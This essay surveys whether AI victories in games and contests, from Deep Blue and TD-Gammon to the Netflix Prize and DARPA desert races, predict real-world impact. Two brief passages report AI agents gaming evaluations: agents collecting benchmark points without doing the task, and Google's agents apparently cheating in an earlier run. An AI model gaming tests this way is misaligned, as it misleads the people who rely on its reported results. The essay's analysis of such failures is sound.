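# Do AI victories in games and competitions predict real-world impact? The record from Deep Blue to the Mathematical Olympiad

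## What it means for a benchmark win to predict real-world impact

Since the 1990s, AI systems have beaten people at many famous games and contests, and after most of these wins people have argued about whether broad practical change would follow. The argument resumed in November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had guided mathematicians for 150 years. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) compared the proof to "move 37", a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, compared it instead to the 1997 chess victory of IBM's Deep Blue,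 which in his view led to little else.

A milestone is a publicised first success at a task chosen in advance, such as beating a champion or reaching a medal score. A fixed benchmark is a test whose organisers set the rules, inputs and scoring beforehand, such as a game, an exam or a labelled set of photographs. Real-world impact means measurable change in what people outside the test do, make, earn or know.

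Volz and Naujoks (2020), in *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards*, reserve the word "benchmark" for a varied set of test cases. They call a match like Kasparov's against Deep Blue a milestone because it poses one narrow problem under one set of constraints. They also point out that usually only one system has solved the problem, using so much computing that extensive further tests are ruled out. Observers therefore learn little from the win about what else the system's method is good for.

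### Four ways a win can matter

The clearest kind of impact is direct use, where someone applies the winning system, or a close version of it, to a practical task. Showing direct use requires actual users, a job they previously did by other means, and a comparison of results with and without the system, not just an announced partnership.

Technique reuse happens when people apply the method behind the win to other problems, often years later and in other organisations. Shared code, shared staff or a paper that adopts the method by name is evidence that the new system drew on the old one. An experiment in which the new system performs worse without the borrowed part is stronger evidence. Citations alone are weak evidence, since researchers routinely cite famous results.

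A win can also be a signal from which observers learn how fast the field is moving, whether or not anyone ever uses the system. This can only be tested with forecasts that people wrote down before the win and revised after it. The win was a good signal if those revisions made the forecasts more accurate. Finally, a win can lead to mobilisation, in which the publicity draws money, talent and policy attention to AI. This should show up as a break in the trend of budgets, hiring or government plans, ideally with documents in which the people responsible give the win as their reason.

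These can occur independently. Investors might mistake a win for progress, invest heavily in the field, and so bring about the progress they thought they had already seen. A company might retire its system the day after the match, and the win could still be good evidence about the pace of research.

In slides for the World Bank, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan matches kinds of evidence to the stages a technology passes through. Benchmarks test methods and capabilities. Uplift studies test products by measuring how much better people do a task with the tool than without it. Surveys track early adoption, and economic indicators measure the last stage, when people and firms have adapted to the technology. In this scheme, a game victory is evidence about methods. Much of the argument after each victory comes from people trying to infer economic change directly from it.

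### How far a win should move a forecast

Bayes' rule gives the size of the step. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of broad practical change soon at 20%, and then a system wins a famous contest. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) If change really is near, a win like this was 90% likely to have happened by now. If change is not near, it was still 60% likely, because a determined team with a large computer could have managed it anyway. Then:

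P(near | win) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 27%

The forecast has barely moved. If a win were only 10% likely in a world where change is not near, and everything else stayed the same, the forecast would be 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%. The difference between the two forecasts comes entirely from how likely a win is when broad change is not near.

A shocking win can be weak evidence of real-world change. Suppose the win was 9% likely if change is near and 6% likely otherwise. Few people would have expected it, yet it would raise a 20% forecast of change only to 27%, because the update depends on the ratio of the two likelihoods, not their size. An unexpected victory is a good reason to revise forecasts about Go or mathematics, but whether it should change a forecast about hospitals is a separate question.

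Wins are weaker evidence when they are not independent. Three independent wins, each with a ratio of 90 to 60, would raise the forecaster's estimate from 20% to about 46%. But if one laboratory wins three similar games with one method, the later wins were likely after the first whether or not change is near, so they should raise the estimate much less.

So the disagreement is mostly over a single number, the chance of seeing the win anyway. Outsiders often cannot estimate it. When OpenAI released a large batch of mathematical results in October 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that the system might be "a legitimate step toward AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in all areas) or might have no generality at all. Because the company had not described its procedure or failure rate, he concluded that readers of the report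 had almost no way to tell.

### Why winning and use come apart

In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that people misjudge AI because they infer broad competence from performance on one task. Dozens of laptop programs held higher chess rankings than any human had reached, yet none could explain why a move was good, except that it left the opponent with worse options, or teach the game except as a sparring partner. His *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (MIT Technology Review, 2017) traced the mistake to how we judge people. A stranger who gives clear street directions probably also knows how to pay on the bus, because in people such abilities come together. We make the same inference about machines, but a program that could label a photograph "people playing Frisbee in a park" had no way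 to answer whether a person can eat a Frisbee. Today's language models answer such questions easily, but the inference is still unsafe wherever a machine's abilities don't come together as they do in people.

Exam designers try out each question on a sample of people and keep the ones that separate stronger candidates from weaker ones, as an article in Communications of the ACM explains. That procedure guarantees nothing about candidates who are not human. The best-known case is the bar exam, on which OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that this score reveals very little about the ability to practise law, because the exam gives too much weight to subject knowledge and too little to skills that are hard to measure in a standardised test. *Promises and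 pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024), which they wrote with Peter Henderson, argues that lawyers should decide where to use AI based on evaluations that resemble the intended use.

Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks. Researchers treated scores on these benchmarks as progress towards general vision or general language understanding. Raji and her colleagues argue that the tasks were closer to samples of convenience, chosen without a theory of vision or language. They quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who wrote that many researchers had competed to classify irises and mushrooms in two standard datasets,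 with no visible effect on botany or mycology.

Their history of the practice is more encouraging than their verdict. From the mid-1980s, the US defence research agency DARPA and IBM promoted speech recognition and machine translation contests with a public training set, enrolled competitors and a neutral scorer. In those fields the test was a sample of the job, so a better score was reasonable evidence of a better product. Raji and colleagues mostly leave game-playing out of their analysis, but by their standard a win in a game is weak evidence of real-world impact, because the match is not a sample of any job outside the game.

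Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Sanmi Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate* (2026), lists the forms this takes in AI: test questions leak into the training data, developers train specifically for the test, and software agents collect the points without doing the task. The cruder kinds of cheating are harder in a live match against a champion because the opponent keeps producing new positions, but a team can still build a machine that can do nothing except win the match.

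Even a perfectly valid test doesn't remove the lag between a milestone and wide practical use. The standard example is the electric motor, a case that economists associate with the historian Paul David and that Narayanan and Kapoor made their central analogy. Inventors had the motor in the 1880s, but according to a summary of the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, factories saw productivity gains only in the 1920s, because owners had to redesign their buildings around the new way of producing. In the newsletter of the same name that followed the essay, Kapoor and Narayanan expect equivalent delays for AI because firms must build products, change how they organise work, and deal with regulation. Brooks found similar delays on factory floors, where one large maker of industrial controllers told him it aimed for three software upgrades every twenty years.

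Success in a competition may not predict impact even in a closely related industry. Monte Carlo tree search, a way of choosing moves by sampling many possible continuations, did very well in game-playing competitions for about a decade. Volz and Naujoks report that it had far less effect on the commercial video game industry, where one would expect it to be adopted first. They suggest that studios on tight budgets could not justify the cost of learning it without clearer evidence of the benefit.

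However, sceptics can cite lag to explain why a win will change nothing soon, and enthusiasts can use it to defend a win that has changed nothing so far. Neither argument can be tested unless it includes a date by which the effect is expected.

### The case that wins carry over

Researchers once held that serious progress on chess would yield techniques for real-world problems. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) rejects that idea but still supports using games to measure intelligence, provided there are enough of them. The paper starts from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of an agent's intelligence as the sum of the rewards it can expect across all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. A program built only for chess would score well in one environment and earn almost nothing in the others. A single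 method that won at many unrelated games without being redesigned would score well in many, and its success would be hard to attribute to a trick that suited one game.

In the Bayes example, generality lowers the chance of seeing a win even if no real-world impact follows, which is the main reason recent wins might deserve more weight than Deep Blue's. Deep Blue was built for chess. A language model tested on an exam is often the same model that customers can already use for other work, so nobody has to build a new system before direct use can begin. That removes one of the delays on Kapoor and Narayanan's list, but the delays from reorganisation and regulation remain.

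The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made a bolder claim about methods. After the Riemann proof, he wrote that the methods should extend to making AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including AI research itself (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). His claim is limited to work that someone can easily and reliably check as right or wrong. Tests can reveal a fault in a program within seconds, while a drug can take years to fail. Marcus sees the same limit. He stresses that the proof relied on Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof, and on a vast library of mathematics that people had written for it. He thinks neither is of much value for open-ended problems in biology, business or robotics. The two men differ chiefly over how much of the world's important work is easy to test.

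There is also evidence that benchmark progress can reflect real improvement. Koyejo cites a 2019 experiment in which Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet. Every model's accuracy fell by eleven to fourteen percentage points, but the ranking of the models barely changed, so the original scores had overstated accuracy while still tracking improvement. This supports using benchmarks to guide research. It does not show that the gains carry over to deployment, because the new photographs tested the same task as the old ones. Koyejo also cites interviews in which academics found public benchmarks suitable for tracking research, while people in product and policy work often judged them inadequate for substantive decisions.

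*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the forum LessWrong, concedes that benchmarks can miss real-world usefulness and that adoption is slow where safety is critical. It still rejects their conclusion and holds that AI might change human life more than any earlier technology. Slow adoption could delay a change of that size without preventing it.

### Limits of arguing from famous cases

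Any list of celebrated wins is a biased sample. Companies enter contests they think they can win, which favours tasks that are easy to score and easy to practise. Failed attempts get less attention and are forgotten. Technologies that spread without a public contest, such as spam filters, are left out even when they change daily life. We therefore cannot use the share of famous wins that led to wide use as the probability that the next one will.

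The same filter can operate within a single announcement. In May 2026 Google reported that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from one prompt for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with three colleagues, found further down Google's post that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that the agents had appeared to cheat in an earlier run. The post did not give the number of trial runs, and the headline would have been the same whether the agents had succeeded in their only attempt or in one of fifty.

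A win is better evidence of real-world impact when people named the test long beforehand. Yudkowsky argues that with earlier results in mathematics, one could fairly ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it, but that people had singled out the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign.

It is harder to decide how much credit a win deserves for a later success. A successful system usually draws on a lot of earlier work, and the method that a contest made famous is often much older than the contest. Deep learning, as Brooks points out, updated a training algorithm that was already thirty years old. The later success may owe something to the win, to the older idea behind both, or to faster chips, and no one can know what would have happened without the match. Credit is hardest to assign for mobilisation, because money that arrives after a win may have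 been on its way already.

The answer also depends on when impact is measured. In MIT Technology Review, Brooks gives the example of GPS. Its first satellites were launched in 1978, and the US military nearly cancelled the programme several times in the 1980s. Its first operational use for its original purpose, the precise delivery of munitions, came in 1991. Anyone assessing the programme in 1990 would have found twelve years of spending and no impact.

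## Chess and backgammon in the 1990s: Deep Blue and TD-Gammon

Researchers picked chess as a test of machine intelligence long before any computer could play it well. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon published the first article on programming a computer to play chess. He chose the game because its rules and goal were exact and it was neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult. He thought a good program would force people either to admit that machines could think or to narrow what they meant by thinking. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, three founders of AI research, wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor".

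In *Heuristic Problem Solving*, an address to operations researchers in November 1957, Simon and Newell (1958) predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. When the computer scientist William Rapaport later emailed Simon to ask where the prediction had appeared, Simon called it and three others "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again (Rapaport and Simon, 1998).

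### The fruit-fly argument

In 1965 the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod justified the expensive computer time he was using for chess by calling chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence. Geneticists learned much of what they know about heredity from drosophila, a fruit fly, and the AI researchers who repeated Kronrod's phrase meant that chess was also a simple system from which they could learn about complicated ones.

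The historian Nathan Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, argues that chess narrowed AI research much as the fruit fly narrowed genetics. Once geneticists had settled on the fly, they favoured the questions it suited, such as how traits pass from parent to offspring, and neglected embryology. Chess, in his account, steered AI researchers towards deep search. Shannon had described two kinds of program. Type A examines every move to a limited depth, while Type B picks out a few promising moves and follows those, as people do. Shannon preferred Type B but worked out only Type A in detail. Type A programs were easy to write and hard to break, and they played better on faster computers. Chess also had numerical ratings and regular tournaments, so programmers could demonstrate progress when much of AI had little to show. After a Type A program called Chess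 4.0 won the early American computer championships in the 1970s, programmers almost completely abandoned Type B.

Chess programmers also abandoned Newell and Simon's goal of a program that made good moves for the right reasons. Newell and Simon had wanted this because they valued chess as a way to study human thought, but tournaments score only the results of games.

Ensmenger's case is strong for chess programming but weaker for AI as a whole. In the same decades, other researchers built expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists, and he contrasts these with the chess programs. He cannot show what AI would have achieved if researchers had cared less about chess, but he does show how a contest can lead researchers to adopt the methods that win it, even when the people who set it hoped for something else.

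### How Deep Blue chose a move

A chess program cannot follow every line of play to the end. By Ensmenger's figures, a typical master game has 84 single moves with about 38 legal choices at each, which gives more than 10^130 possibilities. So the program looks ahead a limited number of moves and scores each resulting position, with a positive score if White stands better. It then works backwards, assuming that White will always choose the highest available score and Black the lowest, a procedure called minimax.

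Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same answer with less work. Suppose White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. (The scores are invented.)

| White's move | Scores after Black's replies | Value of the move to White |
|---|---|---|
| A | +3, +5, +4 | +3 |
| B | +1, skipped, skipped | at most +1 |
| C | +6, +4, +7 | +4 |

The program first scores all three replies to A and finds that White can count on +3. The first reply to B scores only +1. Black could choose that reply, so B is worth at most +1 and cannot beat A, and the program skips the other two replies. Every reply to C scores better than +3, so the program examines all three, and White plays C. The program has scored seven positions instead of nine.

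The saving grows quickly with depth. If every position offers 30 moves, a search six single moves deep ends in 729 million positions. A program that always tried the best move first would need to score only about 54,000 of them. Guessing well which moves to try first therefore matters a great deal, and Deep Blue began with captures, starting with low-value pieces taking high-value ones.

In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) described the machine they had built at IBM. It combined a commercial parallel computer, the RS/6000 SP, with 480 chips made only for chess. One of the computer's 30 processors searched the first few moves and passed the resulting positions to the others, which searched a little further and left the last few moves to the chips. Deep Blue averaged 126 million positions a second in searches longer than a minute during the 1997 match. The usually quoted speed of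 200 million was typical of quiet positions. In three minutes the machine could examine every line to a depth of about twelve single moves, and it followed forcing sequences, such as a series of checks, much further.

Such a search depends on how the program scores the positions it reaches. Deep Blue's scoring function added up values for about 8,000 patterns, and the team set most of these values by hand. For example, a rook stuck behind its own pawn normally has little room to move. But if the pawn was in a position to capture an enemy pawn, and so clear the way, the rook earned about half the value it would have had with no pawn in front of it. Campbell and colleagues write that this rule was critically important in the second game of the 1997 match. Grandmasters also compiled a library of about 4,000 opening positions. Machine learning played only a small part. Using one automated tool,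 the team found that it had set the values for pawns sheltering the king too low, and raised them.

### The two matches

In February 1996 an earlier version of Deep Blue with 216 chips won its first game against Garry Kasparov. According to the Computer History Museum's *Challenging the World Champion*, no reigning champion had lost a tournament game to a computer before. Kasparov still won the match 4–2. The team then more than doubled the number of chips, but spent most of the time before the rematch on the scoring function. In May 1997 Deep Blue won the rematch 3.5–2.5, with two wins, one loss and three draws.

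In *20 Years after Deep Blue*, a Scientific American interview, Murray Campbell recalled thinking that a drawn match was the most likely outcome. Kasparov asked for another match, but IBM refused, saying it had achieved its goal. The 1997 machine played only six games in total, too few to earn a chess rating, so the match was weak evidence that it was better than Kasparov.

The trend in search speed behind the result was clearer. According to IBM's company history page *Deep Blue*, an MIT program of 1962 could evaluate 1,100 positions a second, so search speed had grown more than a hundred-thousandfold in 35 years. When IBM hired the team in 1989, its members thought victory was a few years away, while other researchers still expected it to take decades. The team had followed search speeds most closely and made the better forecast, but that forecast was only about chess.

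### What people said in 1997

A year before the rematch, the Yale computer scientist Drew McDermott had told his introductory AI class that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. After the rematch, some commentators said that the win had no bearing on AI because Deep Blue merely searched "blindly". McDermott (1997) objected in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* that any real explanation of intelligence must break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent, just as no single neuron is clever. Grandmasters say they don't examine millions of positions, but he argued that people are unaware of most of what their brains do. If a grandmaster's insight comes from comparing the board with 10,000 remembered positions, a computer making the same comparisons would look just as mechanical. McDermott considered Deep Blue unintelligent only because it was so narrow.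 It could not recognise a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won.

He wrote that denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had used the same image in 1996 to reach the opposite conclusion. Hofstadter thought the machine had shown that a player can bypass deep thinking in chess, just as one can fly without flapping. Both men accepted that Deep Blue worked differently from a person, but they disagreed about what counts as thinking.

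John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", was more interested in methods. Reviewing a book on computer chess in the journal Science, McCarthy (1997), in *AI as Sport*, complained that programmers had behaved like geneticists who spend decades breeding fruit flies for racing. They had some science to show for it, but mostly very fast flies. He named two ideas that early programs had used and later ones dropped: discarding unpromising moves early, and recognising that a move which failed in one position would probably fail in a similar one. People also divide a position into parts, analyse each part and then consider how they interact. On a board 8 squares by 32, he argued, people would play almost as well as before, while existing programs could no longer search deeply. (He later added a note that, as he had since learned, Deep Blue did discard some moves deep in its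 search.)

McCarthy wanted tournaments with strict limits on computing, so that programmers would have to find better ideas. He also thought a Go program had to divide the board into parts. He seems to have been wrong about that, because AlphaGo's designers later succeeded without building in any such division.

IBM's website said in its list of frequently asked questions that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence. Richard Korf objected in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, a workshop paper written before the rematch was over, that alpha-beta search with a scoring function was among the oldest techniques in AI. He suspected that IBM was avoiding a label that had lost its appeal through broken promises, including the promise of a chess champion within ten years. Builders of expert systems, which he called the field's most important practical application, had also stopped describing their work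 as AI. Korf hoped that a computer champion would be a public relations triumph for AI. But IBM had told the public that Deep Blue wasn't AI, which makes it harder to believe that the win drew much money or talent into the field.

### What followed from Deep Blue

IBM retired the machine after the match. Its chips and scoring function were specific to chess, so they had no direct use outside the game. Ensmenger adds that IBM never revealed the machine's workings to the satisfaction of researchers. That seems harsh, given the detailed description Campbell and colleagues published four years later.

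IBM mainly claims that Deep Blue's techniques were reused. Its history page says that the Deep Blue architecture was widely applied in financial modelling, and that advances it inspired helped with data mining and drug development. IBM names no system, customer or paper for any of these. IndustryWeek reported that IBM had not developed the RS/6000 SP to beat Kasparov, and that similar systems were already handling hundreds of scientific and commercial tasks at more than 2,800 sites. These tasks included data mining, financial risk and the molecular simulations used in drug research. A simpler explanation for IBM's list seems to be that the match advertised uses the product line already had.

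IBM (2007) made a more specific claim in a press release for the tenth anniversary of the match. It called the Blue Gene supercomputer the descendant of Deep Blue and said that it rested on theories of parallel computing that Deep Blue had pioneered. But Blue Gene engineers Bhanot, Chen and colleagues (2002) wrote in *The BlueGene/L Supercomputer* that two machines for particle physics, QCDSP and QCDOC, had influenced their design, and they did not mention Deep Blue. The short history in IBM's *Blue Gene/L Supercomputer Overview* (2004) also starts with the physics machines, which resembled Blue Gene/L more closely than Deep Blue did. QCDSP had 12,000 small processors and Blue Gene/L was to have 65,536 nodes, while Deep Blue had 30 processors directing its chess chips. Deep Blue could hardly have pioneered parallel computing, since it ran on a commercial parallel computer and its builders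 put the efficiency of their own parallel search at only about 8 to 12%.

There is better evidence that Deep Blue mobilised effort inside IBM. In 1999 the company founded a Deep Computing Institute to apply advanced computing to technical and business problems, and it says it was building on its experience with Deep Blue. This was a real effect on the institution, although IBM doesn't say in its account what the institute achieved.

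AI researchers took little from Deep Blue, partly because its main ideas were already decades old. In *Research & Re-search*, a doctoral thesis on game search, Plaat (1996) listed many fields that the study of two-player games might help, from theorem proving to parallel computing. He conceded that ideas from game playing reached mainstream research slowly, and that the reasons were not all scientific. When Scientific American asked Campbell what he had carried over into his later work, he mentioned a sensible lesson that can be applied without Deep Blue's code or chips: people and machines approach problems in complementary ways and often do better together.

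Chess itself did change. IBM says its upgrades led to better training tools, and links the rise of Indian players to computerised training. It notes that Veselin Topalov used a Blue Gene computer to prepare for his 2010 title match. Most of the credit probably belongs to ordinary chess software, which had a separate history. Microchess, a program for home computers, had sold more than 50,000 copies long before Deep Blue existed. In 2006 a commercial program, Deep Fritz, beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2 on a personal computer, searching about 8 million positions a second. This showed that McCarthy had been right that champion-level chess needed far less computing than Deep Blue used.

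Marcus's verdict that Deep Blue led to little else is therefore close to the record, whether or not it fits the Riemann proof.

### TD-Gammon and temporal-difference learning

Gerald Tesauro was teaching a computer to play backgammon at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center while Deep Blue's builders worked at the same laboratory. In *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, Tesauro (1992) tested whether a learning method that Richard Sutton proposed in 1988 could handle a complex problem. Two dice give 21 different rolls, with about 20 legal moves for each, so a single turn in backgammon has some 400 continuations, compared with 30 to 40 in chess. This makes deep search impractical, so a backgammon program has to judge positions well without looking far ahead.

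Tesauro's previous program, Neurogammon, had learned from recorded games between experts. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes its successor, TD-Gammon, which learned by playing against itself. TD-Gammon used a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers called weights, to estimate from a description of the board how the game would end. The network chose the moves for both sides by scoring every legal move and taking the best. Its weights were random at first, so the early games were aimless and could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in a normal game.

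After each move, the weights w changed according to this rule:

w(t+1) − w(t) = α × [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] × Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y(k), summed over k = 1 to t

Here Y(t) is the network's estimate at move t, for instance of White's chance of winning. Suppose it rises from 0.50 to 0.60 one move later. The later estimate is probably better informed because it is closer to the end of the game, so the rule treats the difference of 0.10 as an error in the earlier one. The gradient ∇Y(k) gives the direction in which to change each weight to raise the estimate for position k. The number α is small, which keeps each change small. λ sets how far back the correction reaches. If λ is 0.5, the current position gets the full correction, the one before it half, and the one before that a quarter.

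When the game ends, the actual result replaces the next estimate, so if White wins, the network compares its last estimate with 1. Over many games, information about who won spreads back from the final positions towards the opening.

A network given only the positions of the pieces learned to hit exposed opposing pieces and play safe within a few thousand games. After 200,000 games it was about as good as Neurogammon, without training on expert games. Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-designed features as extra inputs, and the network became much stronger. The versions that played leading experts used these features, so they had some human knowledge built in.

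| Version | Opponents | Games | Net result for TD-Gammon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel, Malcolm Davis | 51 | −13 points |
| 2.0 (1992) | Leading players at the World Cup of Backgammon | 38 | −7 points |
| 2.1 (by 1995) | Bill Robertie | 40 | −1 point |

TD-Gammon played almost as well as the best players in the world, but it had no famous victory. An older program, Hans Berliner's BKG, had beaten the reigning world champion in 1979, but in a short match, which luck with the dice can decide. Robertie, a former world champion, estimated that BKG would have lost 0.3 to 0.4 points a game against world-class opponents, more than even the first version of TD-Gammon. Dating progress in backgammon by BKG's win would have placed the breakthrough more than ten years too early.

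TD-Gammon also changed how people played. For thirty years, experts who opened with a roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 had nearly always moved a piece to an exposed point, hoping to build a strong position there if the opponent missed it. In 1992 Robertie published an analysis by TD-Gammon that favoured moving one of the rear pieces instead. A few top players tried this and won tournaments with it, and by 1995 the old move had virtually disappeared from competition. This is a small real-world impact, but the evidence for it is better than for most of what IBM credits to Deep Blue.

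### Why the method took so long to spread

Tesauro mentioned encouraging early results with temporal-difference learning in chess, Go and Othello, but the self-taught chess and Go programs of the 1990s were far weaker than the best players. He had seen several reasons why backgammon might suit the method unusually well.

Dice push a program learning backgammon into varied positions. In a game without chance, a program that plays only itself can repeat a narrow set of moves and become good at nothing else. Dice also help bring games to an end, whereas a chess program moving at random might shuffle its pieces indefinitely and never get a result to learn from. A small change in a backgammon position usually changes the odds only slightly, while moving one pawn in chess can turn a win into a loss. Simple rules, such as avoiding exposed pieces, were enough to make TD-Gammon better than a typical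 human beginner. Chess has no similarly useful simple rules, because the value of a piece depends so much on where the others stand. Other researchers later used self-play and a cruder learning method to train respectable backgammon programs, which suggests that TD-Gammon's success was partly due to the game itself.

Limited training data was a further obstacle outside games. A computer can play backgammon against itself indefinitely, but a program learning to trade shares has only past market data. Tesauro recommended starting with problems that a computer could simulate, and adding randomness to those that lacked it.

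The approach returned to prominence in 2013, twenty-one years after Tesauro's first paper. A team at the London company DeepMind trained neural networks to play Atari video games with Q-learning, another temporal-difference method. The work fitted Tesauro's advice, since an emulator could generate as much play as the team wanted and the program sometimes chose its actions at random. In 2016 AlphaGo, which trained partly by self-play, beat Lee Sedol.

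### Fame and lasting technique

Deep Blue was more famous than TD-Gammon but had less influence on later technical work. One reason was visible at the time. Without its chess patterns, chess chips and opening library, Deep Blue was an alpha-beta search on a parallel computer, and other people already had both of those. TD-Gammon's update rule contains nothing specific to backgammon, so anyone could try it on another problem. A useful question after a win is therefore how much of the system would work on a different task.

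The answer alone would not have produced a good forecast. Someone who backed temporal-difference learning in 1995 for its generality would have waited nearly two decades for a comparable success, with no way of knowing how long it would take. Later successes also did not come from TD-Gammon alone. Sutton had published the method before Tesauro used it, and the Atari team also depended on faster computers and better ways of training large networks.

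Two programs are too few to show that the most famous systems are generally not the ones whose techniques last. Deep Blue became famous for beating Kasparov in a well-staged match, and a self-taught chess program would have made the same headlines if anyone could have built one strong enough to win in 1997.

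## Two prize contests: film recommendations and driverless cars

Chess and backgammon programs met no practical need, but in the 2000s Netflix and the defence agency DARPA offered prize money for solving problems of their own. Netflix wanted better film recommendations, and DARPA wanted military vehicles that could cross rough country without a driver. If a win predicts real-world impact when the test resembles the job, it should have done so in these two contests.

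### The Netflix Prize

In 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its members' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own program, Cinematch. It gave contestants about 100 million ratings, from one to five stars, to learn from.

Netflix measured accuracy by root-mean-square error, or RMSE. Suppose a member gave three films 4, 3 and 5 stars, and a program predicted 3 stars for each. Its errors were 1, 0 and 2 stars. The squares of these are 1, 0 and 4, their mean is 5/3, and the square root of that is about 1.29. A program that missed by one star every time would have the same total error but an RMSE of only 1, because squaring makes large mistakes count for more. Cinematch's RMSE was about 0.95, so the winner had to lower it to about 0.86.

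Netflix tested entries on two hidden sets of ratings. As a contestant recalled in *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*, a public leaderboard showed the scores on one set, but the prize depended on the other, whose scores only Netflix knew. Tuning a program to the leaderboard was therefore not enough to win.

After a year, a team called KorBell had improved on Cinematch by 8.43%. The team had spent more than 2,000 hours combining 107 algorithms, and it gave Netflix the code. According to *Big & Personal*, a 2013 paper by the Netflix engineer Xavier Amatriain, the company's engineers then looked at the two algorithms that performed best. One was matrix factorisation, which learns a short list of numbers for each film and each member. One number might reflect how much action a film contains, and the matching number how much a member likes action. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding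 up the results gives a predicted rating. The other algorithm, a restricted Boltzmann machine, is a small neural network that learns which ratings tend to occur together.

Matrix factorisation had an RMSE of 0.8914 and the neural network 0.8990. A weighted combination of the two reached 0.88, an improvement of about 7.5% on Cinematch, so the other 105 algorithms had added only about one percentage point. Netflix had to adapt the two algorithms to handle more than 5 billion ratings and to incorporate new ones as they arrived. It then started using both, and still used them in 2013.

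BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, the team that passed 10% in 2009, blended hundreds of models. Netflix tested some of the new methods and decided that the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work. It had already got about three-quarters of the improvement it asked for from two algorithms that it did use, so the common story that Netflix paid a million dollars for an algorithm it never used is true only of the final blend.

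The last few percentage points were hard to gain partly because people rate inconsistently. A member might give the same film three stars one week and four the next, and no program can predict the difference. Amatriain notes that this limit on accuracy was fairly close to the prize threshold.

Meanwhile, Netflix was moving from DVDs to streaming. When it posted discs, a star rating was its main evidence that a member had watched a film. With streaming it could see what people played, browsed and searched for, and it had to decide which titles to show them and in what order. Amatriain gives a simple formula for ranking a title:

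score = w₁ × popularity + w₂ × predicted rating + b

The program learns the weights w₁ and w₂ from past behaviour, and b is a constant. The rating that contestants had spent three years learning to predict was now one of several inputs. Netflix also wanted variety, since people in the same household may have different tastes.

RMSE is also a poor measure of how well a program ranks films. Predicting two stars for a one-star film raises RMSE as much as predicting four for a five-star film, although only the second mistake is likely to affect what a member sees near the top of the list.

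The company that ran the contest named the algorithms it adopted, which is good evidence of direct use. The size of their impact is less clear. Amatriain gives no figures for how much they increased viewing or how many subscribers they helped to keep.

### The desert races

DARPA's contests grew out of Congress's call for a third of the army's ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015. In March 2004 DARPA offered $1 million for the fastest driverless vehicle over a course of about 142 miles in the Mojave Desert. Carnegie Mellon University's Sandstorm went furthest, a little over seven miles, and nobody won the prize.

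The failure prompted Sebastian Thrun to enter the next race, which he won. According to the magazine feature *Say Hello to Stanley*, he had recently become head of Stanford's AI programme and had never considered building a self-driving car until he saw the result.

In October 2005, five vehicles completed a new 132-mile desert course. Thrun's team won the $2 million prize with Stanley, a modified Volkswagen Touareg that finished in just under seven hours. Two Carnegie Mellon vehicles came next. DARPA gave the teams a file of 2,935 waypoints, with speed limits and a corridor 3 to 30 metres wide. As Thrun and colleagues explained in their paper *Stanley*, the vehicles did not have to plan an overall route, so the race mainly tested whether they could find the road and avoid obstacles at speed.

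Stanley had five laser scanners on its roof, pointing forwards and down. Each measured the distance to the ground by timing reflected light, and as the car moved, the scans built up a map of heights. A sharp difference in height between nearby points suggested an obstacle. But if a bump tilted the car slightly between scans, flat ground could look like a step. The software therefore estimated how likely such an error was before marking an obstacle. The team tuned this test with records of a person driving, treating the ground the driver had crossed as safe. According to Wikipedia's *Stanley (vehicle)*, logs of human driving also helped the car recognise shadows, which had caused many of the failures in 2004.

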